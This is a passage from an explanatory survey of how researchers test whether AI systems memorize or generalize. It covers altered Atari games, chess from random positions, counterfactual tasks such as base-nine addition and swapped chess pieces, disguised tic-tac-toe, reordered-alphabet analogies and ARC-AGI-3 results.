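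The tester needs evidence that the changed game is easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested about 130 people on 15 games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a changed version for 15 minutes each. Average scores were higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars but also increased the reward, and more clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man. The agents did much worse on the same changes. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

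Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 games because most agents did badly on the changes and the researchers expected people to cope, so the figure of 10 in 15 is weak evidence of how often agents fail in general. On a broader set of about 30 changes in 17 games, every type of agent still got worse overall, but IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert human players.

The human comparison also has a weakness. People always played the changed game last, when they had only about half an hour of experience, so some of their improvement may come from practice. The agents had trained on 200 million frames, or more than five weeks of continuous play, and had far more time to form habits. People also already know that cars are dangerous and that ladders lead upwards.

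Kangaroo and Donkey Kong raise a different problem. In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who must climb to her joey, but can also score points by punching monkeys. Agents tend to learn to fight the monkeys. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemies, they also removed these points. People climbed to the joey and scored more than before, while agents that had never learned to climb to the joey scored nothing.

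New agents trained on the game without enemies also scored zero. Reaching the joey takes a long series of correct actions, and an agent that never succeeds by accident receives no reward to learn from. Removing the enemies therefore made the game harder for agents that had to discover the goal, even though it was easier for people who understood it. The zeros show that the original agents had not learned the intended task, but they do not measure memorization.

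Changes in appearance avoid both problems, since the points and the best strategy stay the same. Some of the agents Blüml and colleagues tested receive a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw picture. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most still did much worse when the objects behaved differently. Ignoring irrelevant visual details had not been enough for them to learn the task itself.

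A similar test in chess could have the network play against Stockfish from Mészáros and colleagues' boards with many knights and rooks, which should be easy wins for any competent player. The network's share of wins would be more informative than how often it picks the move Stockfish ranks highest.

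## Language models in unfamiliar chess positions

General-purpose language models learn chess from text such as game records, opening guides and forum posts. Outsiders don't know exactly what that text contains, but popular opening positions must appear in it many times. A tester can therefore choose positions by how often people have reached them and see whether a model plays worse in the rare ones.

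### From common openings to random boards

Pleiss and colleagues assembled 1,500 positions, 500 in each of three classes:

- Common positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a Lichess database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players.
- For random-move positions, a program played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start.
- For random-placement positions, the program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

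The last two classes exclude any position found in the database. Preparation can help in the common positions. It no longer applies after ten random moves, but some familiar patterns survive because most pieces and pawns are still on the board. Placing the pieces at random breaks up most of those patterns too.

The models received each position as a line of text in which letters stand for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. For example, r3N3 is a row with a black rook, three empty squares, a white knight and three more empty squares. The models had to name the best move and justify it in at most three sentences. Stockfish measured each move's centipawn loss, which Pleiss and colleagues capped at 1,000. An illegal move or an unreadable answer counted as 1,000, the same as losing to checkmate.

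Pleiss and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model was tested at its lowest reasoning setting, and GPT-5 was also tested at a moderate one. The OpenAI answers were collected in September and October 2025 and the others in March 2026.

| Model and reasoning setting | Loss, common | Loss, random moves | Loss, random placement | Illegal, common | Illegal, random moves | Illegal, random placement |
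|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 51 | 493 | 846 | 3% | 29% | 70% |
| GPT-5, moderate | 11.7 | 72 | 298.8 | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 14.0 | 207.2 | 728.6 | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, off | 34.8 | 434.1 | 829.7 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

(Most of the GPT-5 figures follow from percentages and totals in the paper.)

Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. Even with moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost about as much per move on the random boards as it would have by giving away a knight or bishop. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models depend on familiar configurations and cannot reliably apply even the rules of chess without them.

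### Fourteen times worse, or fifty points

Pleiss and colleagues measure generalization by dividing a model's loss on unfamiliar positions by its loss on familiar ones. A ratio closer to 1 means better generalization. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss in every class of position, by 40 points in common positions and by 547 on random boards. The ratio still rose, from about 16 with minimal reasoning to 25 with moderate reasoning, because the loss fell by a larger proportion in common positions. Pleiss and colleagues therefore write that reasoning widens the relative gap.

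They also tested Lc0, a chess engine that combines a neural network with search, and gave it two seconds per position. It lost an average of 25.1 centipawns across all positions. The paper's text gives its lowest and highest class averages, 3.91 and 53.73, without naming the classes. The lowest is almost certainly for the common positions, where every language model also did best, and the highest for random placement. If so, the average for the random-move positions was about 17.7.

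On this reading, Lc0's loss rose about fourteenfold, nearly as much as that of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so by this measure the two generalize about equally well. In points, however, Lc0's loss rose by 50 and GPT-5's by 795. The cap of 1,000 points per move distorts the ratio further, because GPT-5's ratio could not have exceeded 19, while Lc0's could have reached 256.

The rise in Lc0's loss suggests that random boards are harder, or at least that mistakes on them are more damaging. In one common position, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning chose an old-fashioned reply to the Ruy López opening and lost 43 centipawns. In one random position, White was in check and had a pawn about to promote. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning legally answered the check by capturing with a knight, but this let Black stop the pawn, a loss of 992 centipawns.

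Lc0 can use search to solve problems that would defeat a weaker player, so it is too strong to show how much harder these positions are for one. It also learned from games that began from the normal starting position, so its own centipawn loss may rise partly because the patterns it learned no longer apply. A better reference would be a weakened engine that loses about 50 centipawns in common positions, as GPT-5 did with minimal reasoning.

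Pleiss and colleagues tried another correction, leaving out illegal moves and dividing each model's loss by that of a player choosing legal moves at random. In common positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost only about a quarter as much as the random player. On random boards, no GPT model at its lowest reasoning setting beat the random player. But the random player's score covered every position, while each model's score covered only those where it had found a legal move. In most of the missing positions, the player was in check. A player in check often has only a few legal moves, so a random choice may do fairly well there. The models may therefore have been somewhat better than random in the positions where they moved legally.

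### Why the moves were illegal

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their stronger evidence, and these moves also account for most of the loss on random boards. Each illegal move was scored as a loss of 1,000 points, and such moves contributed 516 of Gemini's 729 points and 720 of Claude's 830.

Lc0 played no illegal moves, but it chooses from a list of legal ones, so comparing it on this measure with models that have no such list is unfair. The chess-only network of Mészáros and colleagues had no list, yet it still moved legally on most of the unusual boards.

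Even so, moving legally was harder on the random boards. The player to move was in check in 54 percent of them, compared with 3.4 percent of the random-move positions and 0.4 percent of the common ones. A player in check must escape it by moving the king, blocking the attack or capturing the attacker. Never noticing checks would therefore lead to illegal moves on about half of the random boards, but rarely in common positions.

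Overlooked checks explain much of the result. Depending on the model, 57 to 97 percent of the illegal moves on random boards came in positions with a check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made an illegal move in 21.9 percent of those positions and in 0.9 percent of the others. If only 3.4 percent of the random boards had contained a check, GPT-5's overall rate of illegal moves would have been about 1.6 percent (0.034 × 21.9 + 0.966 × 0.9) instead of 12 percent.

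Models also overlooked checks on more ordinary boards. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made illegal moves in 11 of the 17 random-move positions with a check, so unfamiliar boards may have mostly exposed an existing weakness. Comparing how often models overlook checks in well-known positions and on random boards could test this.

Checks do not fully explain the increase in illegal moves, because GPT-4o's rate still rose from 32.7 percent after random moves to 51.7 percent on random boards when the player was not in check, and the other models' rates rose too. The evidence that unfamiliarity makes models break the rules is therefore good for models that answer at once, but much weaker for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning.

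### Cut-off answers and little time to think

More than half of the 360 Claude answers counted as illegal moves on random boards had been cut off before they gave a move. Pleiss and colleagues limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), and 201 of Claude's 1,500 answers reached the limit, 200 of them on random boards. In these answers, Claude had started to work through the position in plain text, although the instructions asked for only the formatted answer.

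Without the cut-off answers, Claude's rate on random boards falls from 72.0 to 54.3 percent. The true effect is uncertain, because the model may have written more in the positions that were hardest for it. Failing to follow the format is a different fault from being wrong about how the pieces move. Format errors made up less than 1 percent of the other models' answers.

The low reasoning settings matter more. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's illegal moves fell from 70 to 12 percent on random boards and from 29 percent to none in the 500 random-move positions, which were absent from the database. Gemini and Claude might have improved in the same way. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported in early 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top two chess ratings among the language models on its leaderboard. The illegal-move rate of 51.6 percent thus came from one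 of the leading models with its reasoning turned down.

Pleiss and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization, because each 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by 22.5 percent in common positions but by only 3.8 percent on random boards. However, GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens for each common position and 17,000 for each random board. Even perfect play on the random boards, which would reduce the loss by 100 percent, would have averaged only 5.9 percent per 1,000 tokens. The figure for random boards is low mostly because the model worked on them for longer, and any solver may need longer on a harder problem.

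### How people might do

Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on their positions, but they cite an experiment in which chess experts and novices had to detect double checks on a board that showed letters instead of the usual symbols. The players became slower, but their error rates stayed below 1 percent. Those players could see a board, however, and people given only a line such as r3N3, without a board or paper, might overlook checks too.

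Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a related test, has 100 positions, each with a single best move, from computer games that began with six random moves by each side. Five people tried 20 puzzles each. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75 percent, and the other three solved between 40 and 50 percent. No leading model had reached 40 percent when the test came out in December 2025. Strong players evidently miss good moves in unfamiliar positions too, though Epoch AI chose positions in which the simulated player had made a mistake. The test has no familiar positions for comparison, so it does not measure how much scores drop in unfamiliar ones.

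### Small models trained on puzzles

Developers have also trained language models specifically on chess, and some took high scores on chess tests as evidence that the models understood the game. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, challenged this with KinGPT, a much smaller model that can only name a move for a given position. Tang trained three versions on positions paired with their best moves and tested them on 300 checkmate puzzles with 600 positions to solve.

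| Model | Parameters | Trained on | Correct moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzle version | 25 million | 13.3 million puzzle positions | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT, game version | 25 million | 54,681 positions from Stockfish games | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| KinGPT, combined version | 25 million | Both sets | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 3 billion | Chess games, puzzles and websites | 27.9% | 83.7% |
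| RedPajama, the model behind ChessGPT | 3 billion | General text | 1.2% | 19.3% |

KinGPT's combined version also beat C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that explains its moves, by about 70 to 54 percent on puzzles covering 20 themes. The two models were tested on different samples of puzzles.

These results show that a high puzzle score does not require a broad understanding of chess. Tang removed the test positions from KinGPT's puzzle training set, so KinGPT cannot have recalled the answers and must rely on its knowledge of patterns. The comparison does not show how ChessGPT or C1-4B finds its moves, or that either model has memorized the answers.

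The game version may have collapsed because knowledge from games didn't carry over to puzzles, or because it had about 240 times fewer positions to learn from. If a position and its move take about 70 characters, its 25 billion characters of training went through each example some 6,500 times, which encourages memorization. Training a version on 54,681 puzzle positions would show whether the kind of position or the small number caused the failure.

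Small changes in wording also had large effects. In Tang's test, a hint about the coming checkmate cut RedPajama's share of legal moves from 19.3 to 3.1 percent, but raised that of a similar model, OpenLLaMA, from 5.5 to 20.0 percent. The hint raised ChessGPT's accuracy only from 27.9 to 30.5 percent, although ChessGPT's developers had reported a rise from 26.5 to 71.4 percent with a similar hint. A drop in performance on a variant could therefore come from the new wording alone.

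Tang's criticism applies mainly to small models. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), the paper that introduced C1-4B, GPT-5 found the right first move in 96 percent of both the one-move and the two-move checkmate puzzles. KinGPT scored about 85 and 83 percent, respectively. Tang did not test any of the models on shuffled boards or altered rules.

### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

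Another way to look for memorization is to keep a game the same and disguise it. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, did this with tic-tac-toe. In one disguise, the players take turns to claim a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The game is identical to tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a magic square:

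| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. A player who holds 2 and 5 threatens to take 8, which completes a diagonal.

This magic square is a famous puzzle, so Rada and Lisý also added 5 to every number, giving the numbers 6 to 14 and a target of 30. Another version presents the game as crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps. Nine models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent, with reasoning set to high where possible. The table shows how often they chose an optimal move when at least one legal move was a mistake, and how often tic-tac-toe was named in the summary of their reasoning.

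| Model | Optimal, standard | Optimal, numbers 6–14 | Optimal, river story | Named the game, numbers 6–14 | Named the game, river story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 44% | 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 93.7% | 95.9% | 28% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 41% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 58% | 86% |
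| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% | 72.1% | 63% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 70.3% | 26% | 19% |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 84.4% | 42% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% | 83.5% | 54% | 74% |

The disguises made little difference to five of the nine models, including the three strongest. The other four lost between 9 and 25 points on at least one version, though not all on the same one. Rada and Lisý got similar results with Nim, a game in which players remove stones from piles. Most of the changes there were small.

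A model can keep a steady score through memorization if it recognizes tic-tac-toe and recalls how to play it. The best evidence against this is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's play with the numbers 6 to 14, where it named tic-tac-toe in only 26 percent of the summaries but chose an optimal move 99 percent of the time. It may have recognized the game more often without naming it, but the game is short enough to work out from the rules, so the model may not have needed to recognize it.

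The models used more tokens when tic-tac-toe was disguised. GPT-5.4 used about 800 tokens per move in the standard game and 3,600 in the river story, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from about 880 to 2,200. With a strict token limit, their scores might have dropped too. This is one reason the result does not contradict the chess experiment, in which most of the models had to answer almost immediately. Another is that the disguises left the game itself unchanged, while random placement in chess created problems that were new to the models.

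Models can also fail at well-known games. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten games of ordinary Connect Four against a search program of moderate strength. Poor play on an unfamiliar board therefore does not by itself show that a model relies only on memory when it plays well.

### Stronger models and newly invented games

Language models have become much better at standard chess since the Pleiss experiment. In December 2025, *LLM Chess* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3, at a low reasoning setting, a rating of 758. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, both at high reasoning settings, after each played 32 games against chess engines. The two studies use different rating scales, so the gap between their ratings does not measure the improvement. On the second scale, which follows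 Lichess ratings, 2201 is the level of a good club player. In 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a serious mistake 89 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 87 percent.

There appears to be no published test of these models, or of newer ones, on Chess960. The test in which Wu and colleagues swapped the knights and bishops dates from 2023. The nearest recent evidence comes from newly invented games:

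- *DiG-bench* (2026) has 70 new games whose rules the player normally has to discover. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of them without the rules and 69 when it received a short description of the rules with no advice on strategy.
- *GENSTRAT* (2026) generated 50 new games, mostly about betting, and calculated perfect play for 27 of them. In those 27, GPT-6 Astra made a choice that could not be improved on in 99.1 percent of its decisions.

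To support their argument, Pleiss and colleagues point out that leading models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when it was released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent on it. Strong models can therefore now learn and apply rules they have not practised, so the illegal-move rates of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 at low reasoning settings are a poor guide to what the best models can do.

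Smaller models still play poorly. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 8 and 32 billion parameters and no extra chess training, played worse than choosing legal moves at random. A fine-tuned vision-language model also did worse than a model that draws its move on a picture of the board, and the gap was wider on tests designed to separate recall from playing ability.

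The new games have no familiar version for comparison. GPT-6 Astra's results show that it can play well without preparation, but not how much preparation adds to its play in standard chess.

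## Language-model tests with changed rules

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested four leading language models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2) on 11 tasks, each with its usual rules and with changed ones. The scores are now out of date, but later researchers used the same design and argued over what it shows.

### Swapped knights and bishops

In the chess test, the model receives the first four moves of a game, two by each side, and must determine whether they are all legal. In the changed version, the knights and bishops swap squares, which gives one of the 960 starting positions in Chess960.

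In the opening 1. e4 e6 2. Be2 Bc5, for example, each side moves the king's pawn and then brings out a bishop through the gap. This is legal from the standard position but not with the bishops and knights swapped, because White's bishops then start on b1 and g1, where their own pawns block them. The opening 1. e4 e6 2. Ng3 Ng6 is legal only with the pieces swapped, because a knight can reach g3 from f1 but not from b1 or g1.

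Wu and colleagues generated 400 random openings for each version of the test. Half were legal only from the standard position and half only from the swapped one. A model that answers at random, or always answers "legal", therefore scores about 50 percent on either version. A model that applies the standard rules perfectly but does not account for the swap scores 100 percent on the standard version and zero on the changed one.

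GPT-4, when asked to reason step by step, scored 87.8 percent on the standard version and 53.6 percent on the changed one, which is close enough to 50 percent to be chance. If it had ignored the swap, it would have scored about 12 percent. The 53.6 percent score is consistent with guessing throughout, or with following the old rules on about 45 percent of the openings and the new rules on the rest. The other three models scored 60 percent or less on the standard version, so their scores could not fall far before reaching chance, and their small drops are weak evidence for or against memorization.

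For the comprehension check, Wu and colleagues asked where the knights and bishops start, 15 times for each of the eight pieces. GPT-4 named the right square in all 120 answers. It could give the new starting squares but could not use them to follow four moves, possibly because it judged the openings partly by how they look in writing. Moves such as Be2 and Bc5 often follow the king's pawn moves in game records, while a knight never reaches g3 on the second move of a standard game. Such patterns would help on the standard version but be useless or harmful on the swapped one.

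### Sums in base nine

In base nine, the digits stop at 8 and the second column from the right counts nines. To add 27 and 35, the solver adds 7 and 5. That makes twelve, or one nine and three, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. In base ten the answer is 62, also with one carry.

The test includes only sums whose answers differ between the two bases, so a model that ignores the instruction scores zero. Every base-nine sum therefore needs at least one carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base ten need none. This makes the changed version slightly harder, but GPT-4 correctly answered at least 97 percent of the base-ten sums with a carry, so carrying alone was not the difficulty.

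The table shows GPT-4's scores on some of the tasks when it reasoned step by step.

| Task and change | Usual rules | Changed rules | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program prints, with list positions numbered from one | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Placing three objects in a room, with the compass turned 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
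| Legality of chess openings, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET, with one rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Naming a note of a melody, in another key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Logical deduction, from premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The room task gives the clearest sign that familiar rules interfere with changed ones. GPT-4 had to state the new compass directions and place three objects in the same answer. It stated the directions correctly every time but placed all three objects correctly in only 9 percent of the rooms. Random placement would succeed in about 17 percent, which suggests that GPT-4 kept using the usual directions.

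A comprehension check can also include questions that don't test the changed rule. For base nine, Wu and colleagues asked which number follows each of 100 numbers ending in 8 and 100 ending in 0. Only the questions about numbers ending in 8 distinguish base nine from base ten, since 21 follows 20 in both. A model that always counts in base ten would therefore score 50 percent. Claude scored 47.5 percent and PaLM-2 scored 53.5 percent, and with step-by-step reasoning both got fewer than 1 percent of the base-nine sums right. They were probably still working in base ten, so their scores on the sums do not show whether they could add in base nine. GPT-4 scored 90 percent on the check, which is better evidence of understanding, although it could have made 20 mistakes on the 100 questions that distinguish the bases.

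The other number bases help separate familiarity from difficulty. GPT-4 scored 74.0 percent in base sixteen, 60.2 in base eight, 56.5 in base eleven and 38.6 in base nine. Difficulty alone would not produce this order, because base sixteen needs six extra digits and should be harder than base eleven, which needs one. Programmers often use bases eight and sixteen, so both appear in text far more often than nine and eleven.

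GPT-4 had mostly learned a method for addition rather than a list of answers. A model could memorize all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, but memorizing the 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers would be much harder. GPT-4 still got 83.4 percent of four-digit sums right in base ten, compared with 14.6 percent in base nine. It could evidently add long numbers, but its method worked far better in the more familiar base.

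When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples before the question, GPT-4's score on two-digit addition in base nine rose from 38.6 to 88.4 percent, closing most of the gap with its 99.9 percent in base ten. They stress that a gap remained. But 16 examples is very little by Chollet's standard, which considers how much experience a system needs to reach a given skill, so the score without examples greatly understated what GPT-4 could do in base nine.

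There appear to be no published results for later reasoning models on these tasks. In a related test, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave two small models problems whose stated rules contradict ordinary knowledge. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2 to 36.0 percent. The paper concludes that such models repeat learned knowledge instead of applying a new rule. That may not hold for much larger models, several of which kept nearly perfect scores when Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe.

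### An alphabet in a new order

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve many kinds of text analogy about as well as people. In one kind, if the letters *a b c d* change to *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should change to *i j k m*. Hodel and West, and separately Lewis and Mitchell, suspected that the model did well because its training text contained similar puzzles, so they gave models the same kind of puzzle with the alphabet in a new order.

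One such alphabet begins *x y l k w b f z t n j*. An item in the style of the test might be:

- *x y l k* changes to *x y l w*. What does *b f z t* change to?

The last letter has moved one place along the new alphabet, from *k* to *w*. The letter after *t* is *n*, so the answer is *b f z n*. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet would answer *b f z u*. In a harder version, the last letter moves two places, so *x y l k* becomes *x y l b* and *b f z t* becomes *b f z j*.

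GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse with the new alphabets, and the critics concluded that the models' success on the original puzzles depended on the puzzles' similarity to their training data. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) proposed that the models might have understood the analogies but miscounted the letters' positions. Solving these puzzles requires working out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting.

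To test this, Webb and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. It often used programs to find the letters' positions, although they had not told it to. On 120 puzzles, it did about as well as the 196 people in the study. GPT-4 without this tool did significantly worse than the people. When GPT-4 with the tool got an answer right, it usually also explained the rule correctly.

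The critics had shown that scores dropped with the new alphabet, but not that reliance on recall caused the drop, because the new alphabet also made the task harder in a way unrelated to analogy. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could find the rule in an alphabet it was very unlikely to have been trained on, which is good evidence against the claim that it could only repeat familiar analogies.

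Webb and colleagues have weaker evidence that counting was the specific problem. They told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it didn't have the tool, but when it did, they let it write out its reasoning and asked again whenever it declined to answer. Either difference might account for some of the improvement. Testing a version of GPT-4 that could reason in writing but not run programs would have settled this. Counting also seems unnecessary when the letter moves only one place, since the solver can find *t* in the list and read the next letter.

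The two sides' findings are compatible. Even in the ordinary puzzles, a solver applies a general rule to a memorized list, because the only way to know that *m* follows *l* is to have learned it by heart. Changing the alphabet makes the memorized order useless but leaves the rule the same. Both people and models can therefore be expected to do worse, and a lower score does not show that the solver lacks the rule.

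### Famous puzzles made trivial

A farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one other item. If the farmer is away, the wolf will eat the goat, or the goat will eat the cabbage. The shortest solution takes seven crossings. If the rules are changed so that the boat can hold all of them at once, one crossing is enough. A model that still answers "seven" has probably recalled the solution to the famous puzzle.

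Malek and colleagues (2025) collected trivial versions of well-known puzzles. They reported that models that solved the originals often failed on the trivial versions, even when the models could solve a problem with the same logic but a different description.

Repeating the old answer is better evidence of recall than a lower score. As with the simplified Atari games, the changed puzzle is easier, so added difficulty cannot explain the mistake. Solvers would also rarely give the old answer unless they were reciting it. Suppose that solvers who have never heard of the original puzzle say "seven" in one out of 50 answers, while solvers who recite the original always do. The answer "seven" is then 50 times as likely from a solver who is reciting as from one who has never heard of the original. The answer "three" is no evidence of reciting.

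Yes-or-no questions make it harder to distinguish a model that applies the old rules from one that guesses. In the chess test with swapped pieces, every wrong answer is the right answer under the old rules. A guessing model gives that answer half the time, so a model that ignores the swap is only twice as likely to give it.

A model may also repeat the old solution because it assumes that the question contains a misprint. A tester can check this by stating that the puzzle differs from the famous one. The tester can also change the story, for example to a courier with three parcels and a van that holds them all. If the model solves that version, it had the skill, and the resemblance to the famous puzzle caused the error. Bilalić and colleagues used a similar control with chess players when they moved one bishop to rule out the smothered mate.

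*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) similarly tested five models on pictures of a chess starting position with one piece missing or replaced. The models had to count all the pieces or those of one kind. A model relying on memory would answer 32 pieces, or four knights. The models' average accuracy was only 29.9 percent. The three that reason before answering each scored above 26 percent, and the other two scored below 10 percent.

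The models could have scored low because they recalled the usual number of pieces, or because they count badly in pictures. Accuracy was lower still in Chinese chess, at 22.6 percent, even though that starting position is probably less common in the training data. The share of wrong answers that match the usual number of pieces would be better evidence of recall than the overall score.

### Games invented for the test

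Other testers invent games from scratch, so that nobody can have prepared for them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, made the best-known set. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the set's 135 games, which are played on a grid of coloured squares. The player presses keys or clicks on squares and receives no instructions, so they have to discover even the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers and similarities to existing games. Only 25 of the games are public.

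Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts the number of participants at 458. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that completes the level scores

(baseline actions / model's actions)²,

up to a limit slightly above 100 percent. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it scores 25 percent. Later levels count for more, and the total cannot exceed 100 percent.

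The foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, but the average person would not necessarily score 100 percent, because up to eight of the ten people may have failed to finish a given game. The forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's Shortform* that this selection guarantees high human scores while the squared formula penalizes models for being less efficient.

The first part of the objection is fair, but the formula cannot explain the models' very low scores when the test came out in March 2026. The best was 0.5 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation stops a model after about five times the baseline number of actions, so any level it completes scores at least about 4 percent. To average 0.5 percent, the model must have failed to complete at least seven eighths of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily.

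The format may have contributed to these failures. *DiG-bench* recreated five of the public games in text, as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, although it had scored 0.4 percent on the official test. The comparison is not exact, because the public games are easier than the private ones and some puzzles depend on the visual layout.

Another cause was how much information the models retained between actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The model scored 7.8 percent with that software, and OpenAI reported a much better result with software that kept the reasoning. ARC Prize replied that a common setup makes comparisons fairer.

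ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later gave results for both approaches. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7 percent in the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only its visible notes. It scored the 99.9 percent that OpenAI reports with the company's own system for keeping the model's reasoning. The games were the same, so memorizing them does not explain the 37-point difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared the 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard setup.

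The second setup is closer to the human test, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels in this setup. By late November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. The list appears to mix the two setups, so small differences between models mean little. Some other recent models scored far lower, such as Grok 4.7 at 10.1 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8.

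A model has no memorized answers or old habits specific to a new game, so the tester doesn't have to allow for them. But as with other invented games, a high score does not show how much preparation adds to the model's scores on other tests. A low score is also hard to interpret, because it could come from the difficulty of the game, the format or the limits on memory. The human baseline helps the tester judge the difficulty, but it covers only the people who finished.

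New games can also become familiar to models. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when Gemini 3 Deep Think was given the foundation's earlier puzzles, with colours represented only as numbers, it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the benchmark uses. The foundation suspects that developers had trained their models on many similar puzzles, intentionally or not. It therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. Practice on similar games could still have raised the latest scores, but GPT-6 Astra made nearly perfect choices in GENSTRAT's newly generated betting games, which suggests that practice is not the whole explanation.

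*The Othello AI Arena* (Kim, 2025) keeps the familiar game of Othello for comparison and adds versions with a different board size, blocked squares or altered rules. Othello players normally capture pieces by trapping them in a line between two of their own. In one version, that line can pass over blocked squares. Entrants submit programs, which have about 60 seconds to analyze an unseen version and produce a strategy for it. The strategy then has about ten seconds of computing time for the whole game.

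Only early results are available, and they include no scores for language models. A prototype played about 3,000 practice games against itself within the 60 seconds. Its strategy beat some fixed strategies but not the best ones. Fixed strategies generally lost more strength on unseen versions than adaptive programs did, and altered rules seemed harder to adapt to than altered boards.

The human evidence comes from one graduate student with a chess rating above 1800, so it can illustrate human performance but can't serve as a baseline for it. Kim reports that the student recognized the new capture rule within two games. In another version, the player with fewer pieces could take several turns in a row, but the student thought the extra turns were a reward for moving quickly, so he began to play faster. A comprehension check would have revealed this misunderstanding.

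## Benchmarks regenerated with new numbers, wording or problems

In a regenerated test, the tester makes new items that follow the pattern of an existing benchmark and gives models both sets. This allows a comparison that isn't possible with a newly invented game, which has no familiar version. Most of this work starts from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021.

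### Five ways to make new items

One GSM8K problem is about a child's toys. There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. How many balls were in the tube? The answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. A tester can change this problem in four ways:

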